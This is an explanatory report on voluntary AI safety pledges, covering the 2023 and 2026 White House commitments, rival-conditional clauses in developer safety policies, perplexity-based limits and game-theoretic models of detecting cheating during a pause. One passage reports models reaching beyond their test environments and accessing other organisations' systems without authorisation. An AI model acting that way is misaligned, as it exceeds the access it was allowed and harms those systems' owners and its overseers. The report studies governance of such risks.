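# Conditional AI Safety Pledges: Self-Certification, Automatic Lapse and Verification

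## Voluntary safety pledges and the parts of a self-certified one

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the American firms people usually have in mind. The limit keeps moving, so a definition needs a way to measure it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2025 state law, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 compared models with one another instead. For the seven companies that signed in July, promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time. For the eight that joined in September, the scope clause in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* limited such promises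 to models more powerful overall than the best one the company had already produced.

A pledge is a voluntary public promise by an AI developer. Some pledges bind from the day the company announces them. A conditional pledge requires action only once, or only while, a stated condition holds, for example once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A pledge is rival-conditional if the condition is what other developers do, so that a company holds back only as long as its rivals do.

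Most pledges carry no penalty for breaking them, and outsiders can rarely see enough of what a developer does to tell whether it keeps them. Tax authorities cannot inspect every claimant either, so they rely partly on signed self-reports and withhold the benefit from claimants who don't file one. AI developers could similarly certify at intervals that they had kept their pledges. If a developer didn't submit its certificate, its pledge, or a benefit attached to it, would end.

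Developers have commercial reasons to make voluntary safety pledges. The 2023 signatories described red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its faults, as essential to successful products and public confidence. Companies that signed a newer accord in 2026 hoped to give customers and the public more confidence in their systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Developers also have a political reason, since a pledge can fill a place that a law might otherwise fill. The 2023 text presented the commitments as a step towards a legal regime. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball considers the 2026 accord a stopgap for federal legislation that President Trump opposes and Congress cannot agree on.

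Companies can also pledge to do what they already do. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, remarked that the signatories of 2023 might already have been following most of what they promised. Such a promise needs little enforcement and changes little. Enforcement starts to matter when keeping the promise takes money or time that a rival is not spending.

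### Pledges from 2023 to mid-2026

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) gives their names as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. All fifteen made the same eight promises:

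- to red-team new models, with outside experts among the testers
- to share information about risks with one another and with governments
- to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- to reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images
- to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and its limits
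- to give priority to research on societal risks such as bias
- to develop AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer

The commitments differ in how far anyone could hold a company to them. Readers can check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but a commitment to "prioritize research" gives them nothing to test. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same matters came into force. Researchers have since scored how well the companies kept them, but no company had to sign a later statement that it had kept them.

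The next set of pledges came in May 2024 from a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised that by the next summit, in France, it would publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The framework had to include thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. This last promise is a conditional pledge to take a major step. Its trigger, the event or measurement that makes the pledge require action, is crossing the threshold.

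Some developers had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. A framework is usually more specific than a joint declaration because the company writes it around its own models and tests, but the company can also rewrite it.

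In June 2026 Trump ordered another voluntary scheme, under which the government would examine advanced models before release. Officials finished its framework by 1 August. They would not say whether they planned to publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and several leading developers had not seen the details before the briefing. Unless the framework is published, outsiders cannot hold companies to its terms.

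### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models reached beyond the test environments meant to contain them. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic alone had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. On 29 September, as calls for regulation grew, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

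Chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Accord. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips that the others train on. All of these companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. At least three of these non-signing companies had made the 2023 commitments.

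Each signatory agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
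3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls, monitoring and detection from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it might make sense to write the four layers into law one day, and committed to the layers whether or not that happens.

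The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, and Trump himself called it "morally binding". None of the clauses in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which reproduces most of the text, requires a company to show an audit to anyone beyond its own board. The 2023 commitments had companies publish safety evaluations of their models but gave no outsider the job of auditing the company's controls. The Accord gives outsiders that job but lets companies keep the results private.

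The Accord also defines the auditor's role loosely. Business Standard noted that the government appoints no common auditor and the companies have no single testing method to follow. The Accord also has no rules on who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this omission a critical gap. Her example is a firm that helps to design a developer's controls, then agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on them. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but nothing in the reported text excludes the kind of firm she describes.

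Trump defended the light-touch approach by saying that models are too complex for outsiders to come in and examine easily, and he praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw among developers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center took the opposite view, telling NPR in a remark Duball quoted that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump's premise is fair, and it supports having developers report on their own models, but it doesn't justify letting a false or missing report pass without consequence.

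### The milestones of December 2026

The September text set no deadlines. The companies accepted some on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (Musk runs both SpaceX and xAI, the company named on the Accord). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement that CNA reported. The companies are also to announce by then how they will implement the technical controls, which the longer extract in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, describes as "a roadmap and timeline". By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review its compliance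 with the Accord.

The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and no date has been reported for finishing an audit. Only a plan is due for the technical controls, although they are the first of the four layers and the other three exist to check them. The board committee's review comes a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, so a company that hires late in December will probably hold the review with little or no outside evidence. The review is also the only item that the companies aim to complete rather than commit to.

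Trump created the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to send him recommendations, so they are due by about 1 February 2027. Clayton said in October that the government had to make sure the commitments turned into action, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the force is considering mandatory incident reports. A company that misses the January milestones would therefore do so just as officials decide what to recommend. This timing and Clayton's brief put some pressure on companies to meet the milestones, but the Accord itself adds none.

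### Five working parts

A made-up pledge shows what a fuller arrangement would contain. Suppose a developer promises to let outside experts test each new model for two months before release, as long as its three largest rivals do the same. Every six months, its chief executive signs a statement that the company has kept the promise, and an auditor examines the supporting records. If the statement is late, the company has thirty days to supply it before losing its place on a list of firms eligible for certain government contracts.

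The condition is the rivals' conduct, and the promised act is the two months of testing. The developer's statement is a self-certificate, a signed periodic statement that it has kept its own pledge. Without the auditor's check, the certificate would be an unverified self-report, a developer's account of its conduct that nobody outside has checked, even though it is signed. The consequence is the loss of eligibility, and the thirty days before it are a cure period, time to correct a missing or faulty certificate.

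The Accord has two of these parts in some form.

| Part | What it settles | In the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | When the promise binds | No trigger and no reference to rivals; the four layers apply to each signatory that trains and deploys frontier models |
| Promised act | What the developer must do | The four layers, and from 31 January 2027 a set of minimum internal standards |
| Certificate | Who declares that the developer kept its promise, and how often | None; the companies aim to hold one compliance review by a board committee |
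| Check | Who outside the company tests the declaration | An external auditor whom the company hires and who reports to its board |
| Consequence | What follows a breach or a missing certificate | None |

The Accord's lack of a condition is in one respect a strength, because a signatory cannot excuse having no auditor by pointing to a rival's conduct or disputing whether some threshold has been crossed. But a company can do most of what the Accord promises without slowing down, such as setting up a team, hiring a firm or convening a committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the bargain as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Developers attach conditions to promises that would hold them back, and the Accord contains no such promises.

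The board committee's review is the closest thing in the Accord to a certificate. To become one, it would need a named person to sign the result, a recurring date, and a recipient outside the company. These modest additions would give outsiders, for the first time, a way to notice that a company had stopped reporting.

### Two meanings of lapse

If a company stops submitting certificates, the effect depends on what is set to end. Automatic lapse means that a pledge, status or benefit ends without a new decision, either on a set date or when a certificate is missing. Lapse is attractive where regulators are weak or slow, because nobody has to accuse the developer or rule against it. But the term covers two events that give a developer opposite incentives.

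In the made-up pledge, a developer that doesn't file a certificate loses its government contracts, so it has a reason to file on time and, if it has broken the pledge, a reason to file falsely. If a missing certificate instead ended the pledge itself, a developer tired of a burdensome pledge could use the rule meant to enforce it to get out, just by not filing. There can be good reasons to let a pledge end. The 2023 commitments were to give way to regulation, which would have replaced a voluntary duty with a legal one, whereas a pledge that ends because of a missing certificate is not replaced by anything.

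Neither kind of lapse can happen under the Accord as reported. It gives the signatories no licence, contract or legal protection that the government could withdraw, and it has no end date or filing rule that would release them. If one of the six has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, it will have broken a public promise to the White House but will still be bound by it, and under the Accord it risks only its reputation.

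## How conditions are written and who decides they are met

A developer's promise to hold back a model may depend on what the model can do, what rival developers do, or how far safety research has progressed. Someone has to monitor these things, hold the evidence and decide whether the condition has been met. In the commitments developers have published so far, the developer usually does most or all of this itself.

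### What a model can do

Holden Karnofsky described the standard form of these pledges, the if-then commitment, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea the year before. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to install them. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever come can accept the same commitment. The doubters expect it to require little beyond some testing.

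In Karnofsky's main example, the "if" is a tripwire capability, meaning one that triggers the commitment when it appears. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The notes to the primer give rough figures. "Substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no deep expertise. Karnofsky left open how much damage counts as catastrophic but gave the losses from Covid-19 as one reference point.

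Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has this capability, since it would have novices build and release a weapon. Karnofsky went through several substitutes:

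- Volunteers with and without the model attempt laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties but use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous agent.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model over chat, so that researchers learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. They can then turn the transcripts into automated questions.
- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology, or helps a person to answer them.

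Most testing in 2024 was of this last, cheap kind. A model that fails easy questions probably can't coach a novice through hard laboratory work, so failure supports a claim that the capability is absent. Passing is much weaker evidence that the capability is present, because the model may have memorised similar problems, and answering questions is easier than guiding someone at a bench. Once models pass the easy tests, a developer that wants to show its model is still below the tripwire has to pay for a long trial or rely on judgment.

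Tests can also miss a capability that a model has, because the score depends on elicitation, the work testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompting, extra training or tools. Karnofsky therefore suggested leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards are required when tests show a model near the tripwire rather than past it.

The developer holds almost all the evidence for a capability condition because it has the model and decides how hard to push it in testing. It usually also decides whether the result meets the condition. The early frameworks differed mainly in how much discretion they left the developer. OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, and further development of any that scored above "high". Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols"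 if the model reached a threshold too early, so the company still had a choice after the threshold was reached.

### What rivals do

The Carnegie Endowment primer also contains an early version of the rival condition. Karnofsky worried that careful developers would keep their commitments while careless ones rushed ahead. As a partial remedy, he suggested an "escape clause" that would let a developer stop following its commitments if someone who had made none came close to building more capable models. In 2024 he hoped this was not imminent, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of models had all shown interest in such commitments.

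By 2026 Anthropic had made competitors' conduct central to its safety policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), effective from 24 February, separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

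An appendix contains the promises that depend on competitors. These promises also depend on the meaning of "highly capable". Version 3.0 applied the term to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and no competitor soon will | "Clear evidence" about competitors | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
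| Every competitor that has, or soon will have, such a model can make a strong argument of that kind | "Strong evidence" | To match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | A significant effort to match it, though not necessarily a delay |

Suppose one rival is close behind Anthropic and has weak safeguards, or safeguards that nobody outside can assess. Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and cannot show that every rival is safe, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic gave a similar situation as its reason for the rewrite and thought it likely enough to prepare for. Under the standards of evidence, doubt about a rival also releases Anthropic from the promise. To make doubt favor delay, the company could have promised to delay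 unless it had clear evidence that a rival was about to catch up.

The policy gives no number for a "significant lead", in months or in test scores, and the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Whether that belief is correct depends partly on rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to tell whether a situation in the table applied and would have to use its best judgment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on risk assessments and the resulting development plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

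The competitor clauses have the same wording in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the July version it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but an outsider could never show that it had not strongly considered a pause.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, kept safeguards in place while the facts were uncertain. The company could lower them only if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI did the confirming itself, but it had to announce the change, so outsiders would at least know that the clause had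 been used. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same year took rivals into account less openly. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so a model might stay below them if a rival's product already offered the same help.

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave conditional support to an industry-wide slowdown. It concerned recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without people. The company thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. If verification were possible, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

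Before anyone can hold Anthropic to this, someone has to build a verification system good enough to show that nobody is continuing in secret. Well-resourced developers in more than one country also have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and then do so. Even then, Anthropic has only said what it expects to do, which is weaker than a promise.

No one yet has the evidence needed to judge whether this condition is met. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and that whoever continues while the rest pause stands to gain enormously. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification can work for a complex technology, but added that such regimes took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal an extremely complex process of AI arms control. Anthropic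 also acknowledged that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but did not specify these itself.

### A safety milestone

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that would hold until safety research caught up. He had already called for coordinated limits in September, in his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, judged at the time that the plan needed specifics. The November version added a measure. According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, developers would commit not to cross common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expected that AI could help bring about fundamental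 advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that progress might then outpace monitoring.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point a model gives every possible next token a probability. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the tokens that actually occurred the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

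perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity works well for setting a limit in some ways, because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute quickly. Developers can also often forecast it before a training run ends, so they could stop before reaching a limit.

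Perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, however, because each laboratory divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models give a 1,000-character passage the same overall probability, e^(−500). A model that splits the passage into 200 tokens has a perplexity of e^(2.5), or about 12.2, while one that splits it into 250 has a perplexity of e^2, or about 7.4. The second figure looks much better, although both models predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and a common standard would need to require it.

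Other differences are harder to remove. A model does better on text it saw in training, so the test passages have to be new to every model, and an outsider would have to keep them secret. Later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length, can worsen its perplexity while making it more useful, so a standard would have to specify the stage of training at which developers measure perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from tools or from hours of work on one problem, which may be why Pachocki wanted other measurements as well.

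Developers normally advertise their best scores, but a limit on perplexity also gives them a reason to want a poor one, because a poor score lets them continue. To get one, a company could submit an earlier version of its model or test the model in an unfavourable setting. An outsider can easily check the arithmetic but has to trust the developer about which model was tested.

The other half of the condition, the milestone, is less developed. According to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026), Pachocki wanted an industry standard to define it and did not specify the initial limit or a starting date. A concrete milestone might be that a company's monitoring catches a stated share of deliberately planted misbehaviour in tests that outsiders design. Without one, the companies' own researchers would have to decide whether they understood their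 models well enough to go on.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal the same day. He wanted frontier developers to agree, by the time such models first come into use, on how to evaluate them and how to attack their safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he linked this to the White House Accord, under which the companies had already agreed to work out common standards. The companies can negotiate under the Accord, but it doesn't give anyone the job of ruling on whether a company has stayed under a limit or reached a milestone. Until the companies agree on a limit, the proposal doesn't restrain any of them.

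### When the developer that pays also judges

A developer that judges whether its own pledge's conditions are met has a stake in the result. Finding a dangerous capability in its model may force it to buy expensive safeguards or stop work, so it has a reason to conclude that the capability is absent. When the condition is a safety milestone, the developer gains by declaring success early.

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem in its own policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists it among the justifications for the February rewrite. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has described this pressure to declare capabilities absent, though he thinks Anthropic made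 no unreasonable calls under it. He was in a good position to see the decisions, but he works for the company that made them, and outsiders have no record to check his view against.

This can go wrong even when a company acts in good faith. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it did not rely on those assessments alone and also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. But when a test no longer gives a clear answer, the company has to use its judgment, and it can resolve each close call in the less burdensome direction without ever making a false statement.

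In an earlier self-review, published in October 2024, Anthropic reported some ordinary lapses. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and it had finished another set of evaluations three days late. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the testing worse. Both judgments may well be right, but Anthropic alone decided how much the lapses mattered, and outsiders know about them only because it chose to publish them.

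The developer can also change the condition itself. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice between February and July 2026. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if it contributes to "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company said it would not count a constant or slowing pace as dramatic acceleration, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of a runaway process, since a steady pace suggests that none has begun. Anthropic also logged the change publicly and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, a company that can rewrite a condition when it is close to meeting it can avoid ever meeting it.

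Anthropic's outside checks address only part of this problem. Version 3.0 of its policy requires external review of a risk report when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether both conditions are met, so they control whether the review is required. An April amendment reduced management's control by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the reviewer. A third party also reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were sound.

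Version 3.0 did reduce the pressure on Anthropic as the judge of its own thresholds, mainly by reducing the consequences of its judgment. If crossing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do, the company has less reason to deny having crossed it, and its risk reports may become more candid. However, a report that a model is dangerous no longer has to lead to a pause.

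### Whether a rival-conditional pledge ever comes due

Critics can fairly object that a promise to stop when everyone else stops may never require a company to do anything. When Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause in June, Fortune (2026) described it as unlikely because the companies were racing one another and three of the main ones were approaching stock-market listings. Anthropic had confidentially filed paperwork for its own listing the week before, and some observers wondered whether the warning was partly meant to raise interest in the share sale. If the condition is very unlikely to be met, a company gets credit for offering restraint while giving up almost nothing.

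Anthropic replies that one developer can pause at once but "accomplishes much less" by doing so, because the pause changes who is in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a serious point about a risk that several companies create together, but a weaker reason for giving up all unilateral restraint. A company that withholds a dangerous model removes the danger from that model, even if a rival later builds another. The delay may also give defenders time, and more of it if the rival is further behind. The "significant lead" clause fits this logic because a delay by a clear leader slows progress at the frontier, and the clause can bind Anthropic without any rival's agreement.

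Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, took that argument to be about a pause without China. He asked Amodei to say outright whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. This is a good question for anyone whose pledge depends on what rivals do, because a developer that would refuse to pause even if every rival agreed is not waiting for its rivals. Amodei has also promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of why the company would recognise that point and then act on it.

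The reply therefore justifies having a rival condition, but not leaving it vague or letting the beneficiary judge it. It also implies that if the lack of verification is what prevents a joint slowdown, a developer that means its offer should help build the verification and open its own training to it first. In June Anthropic committed to research such systems and to hold discussions with other companies, governments and researchers. Outsiders can check its progress on that now, years before anyone could test whether it would stop.

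### Rewriting a vague condition

No outsider can yet test for a "significant lead", since a rival's best model may be one it has not released. Conditions about capability are easier to repair. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic already maintains safeguards for this threshold, so new wording would not change much for the company today. Using the figures and the harmless laboratory tasks from Karnofsky's primer, the condition could read:

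> An outside laboratory, which we do not choose, will give volunteers a fixed set of harmless tasks that stand in for the hardest steps of making a named weapon. The volunteers will have a college education, no specialist training, $50,000 and six months. A model meets this condition if more than 10 percent of those who use it complete the tasks and they succeed more often than volunteers without it. The laboratory will publish whether the model met the condition. Until then, we will apply the safeguards as if the model had met it.

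The trial could be small. If the true success rate were 10 percent, the chance of 29 volunteers all failing would be 0.9²⁹, or a little under 5 percent, so 29 failures in a row would be fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower. The trial would need many more people to settle a result close to 10 percent, or to compare these volunteers reliably with those who lacked the model.

Six months is a long wait in this industry, and a developer will want an answer sooner. The last sentence of the condition puts the burden of that wait on the developer, who must keep the safeguards on until the question is settled. For models that are plainly too weak to matter, the laboratory could set an inexpensive written test in advance and clear any model that fails it. Experts would still argue about whether the harmless tasks resemble the real ones closely enough, but they could do so before the trial,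 when neither they nor the developer knew which answer would be convenient.

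## When a pledge that depends on rivals holds

Even if several developers agreed to hold back on terms an outsider could test, each could gain by secretly carrying on while the others waited. In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both hold back than if neither does, but each does better by breaking ranks, whatever the other does. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone.

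If two developers interact only once, both break their pledges. But developers compete for years, and a company that breaks its pledge now may lead its rivals to abandon theirs for good. Whether that threat deters cheating depends largely on how quickly rivals detect it.

### The price of slow detection

Suppose each developer gains c per period from mutual restraint, relative to an open race, which counts as 0. A developer that advances in secret still benefits from the others' restraint and gains an extra g per period. The others discover the cheating after L periods and end the agreement, after which everyone gets 0. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a gain of 1 next period. It reflects impatience and the chance that the agreement will soon stop mattering.

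A developer that keeps the agreement gets c now, dc in the next period, d²c in the one after, and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − d). A cheat gets c + g for L periods and then nothing, which adds up to (c + g)(1 − d^L)/(1 − d). Restraint pays at least as well as cheating if c ≥ (c + g)(1 − d^L), or

g/c ≤ d^L / (1 − d^L)

The left side is the temptation to cheat relative to the value of restraint. If d = 0.9 per quarter and rivals discover cheating after one quarter, the bound is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so restraint is the better choice even if a secret advance adds nine times what restraint is worth. If they need four quarters, the bound drops to about 1.9, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.656. If they need eight, the bound is below 0.8, and a fairly modest temptation is enough to break the agreement.

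A quarterly self-certificate that nobody checks doesn't bring L down to one quarter, because a company willing to train a model in secret will also sign a statement that it hasn't. L remains the time it takes for a leak, a whistleblower or a suspiciously good product to expose the cheat.

If an auditor has a chance q of catching a cheat each quarter, the condition becomes g/c ≤ dq/(1 − d), which is 9q in this example. A one-in-four chance gives a bound of 2.25, slightly higher than the bound for certain discovery after a year, because the auditor sometimes catches the cheat early.

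The game's assumption that discovery puts a cheat back level with everyone else is too optimistic, because a secret advance may create a lasting lead. If rivals discover the cheating after one quarter and the lead is then worth 10c, as much as permanent restraint, no agreement can hold, however small g is, because the cheat has nothing to lose by being found out.

### Why warning time shrinks during a pause

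In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long rivals have before a secret advance overtakes them. Two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop improving their AI systems while continuing safety research. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, the spread of ideas developed by the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it draws closer. If it carried on in secret, it would therefore need 12 months to close the six-month gap. The leader has those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own work.

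This warning time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips, even though the capability gap stays the same. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every twelve because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating after two years therefore has four times the research capacity of one that cheats on the first day. The time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it cheats at the start to 8.6 months if it waits one year and 5.7 if it waits two.

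Each country has to monitor the other closely enough to deter cheating, and the monitoring has to cost less than the country gains from the agreement. In Gan's units, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, a race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If a country cheats and its rival responds in time, the cheat gets only 1. A detection chance of about 32 percent is therefore enough to deter cheating, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

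As the warning time shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep the same chance of detection. Once the warning time falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9 in the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Until then, cooperation is supportable, meaning both countries could join and comply in their own interest. Both countries racing is also a stable outcome throughout.

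The figure of 18.9 months is an illustration, and it moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart after discovering the cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
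| The follower matches the leader's research capacity and gains nothing from diffusion | Never supportable |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Gan acknowledges choosing the payoffs without evidence on how much countries value survival or control. The example also fixes the warning time for a secret advance by the leader at 12 months and assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm. It counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in the same calibration the leader would still reach the final capability level first after a scheduled restart. When Gan replaced the illustrative risks with the much higher ones from the scenario behind the model, cooperation was supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by restarting,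 so its threat to restart was not credible.

Companies would probably have less warning than these two countries, because warning times start out shorter when rivals are nearly equal. In the main example, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce, and leading AI developers are much closer to one another than that.

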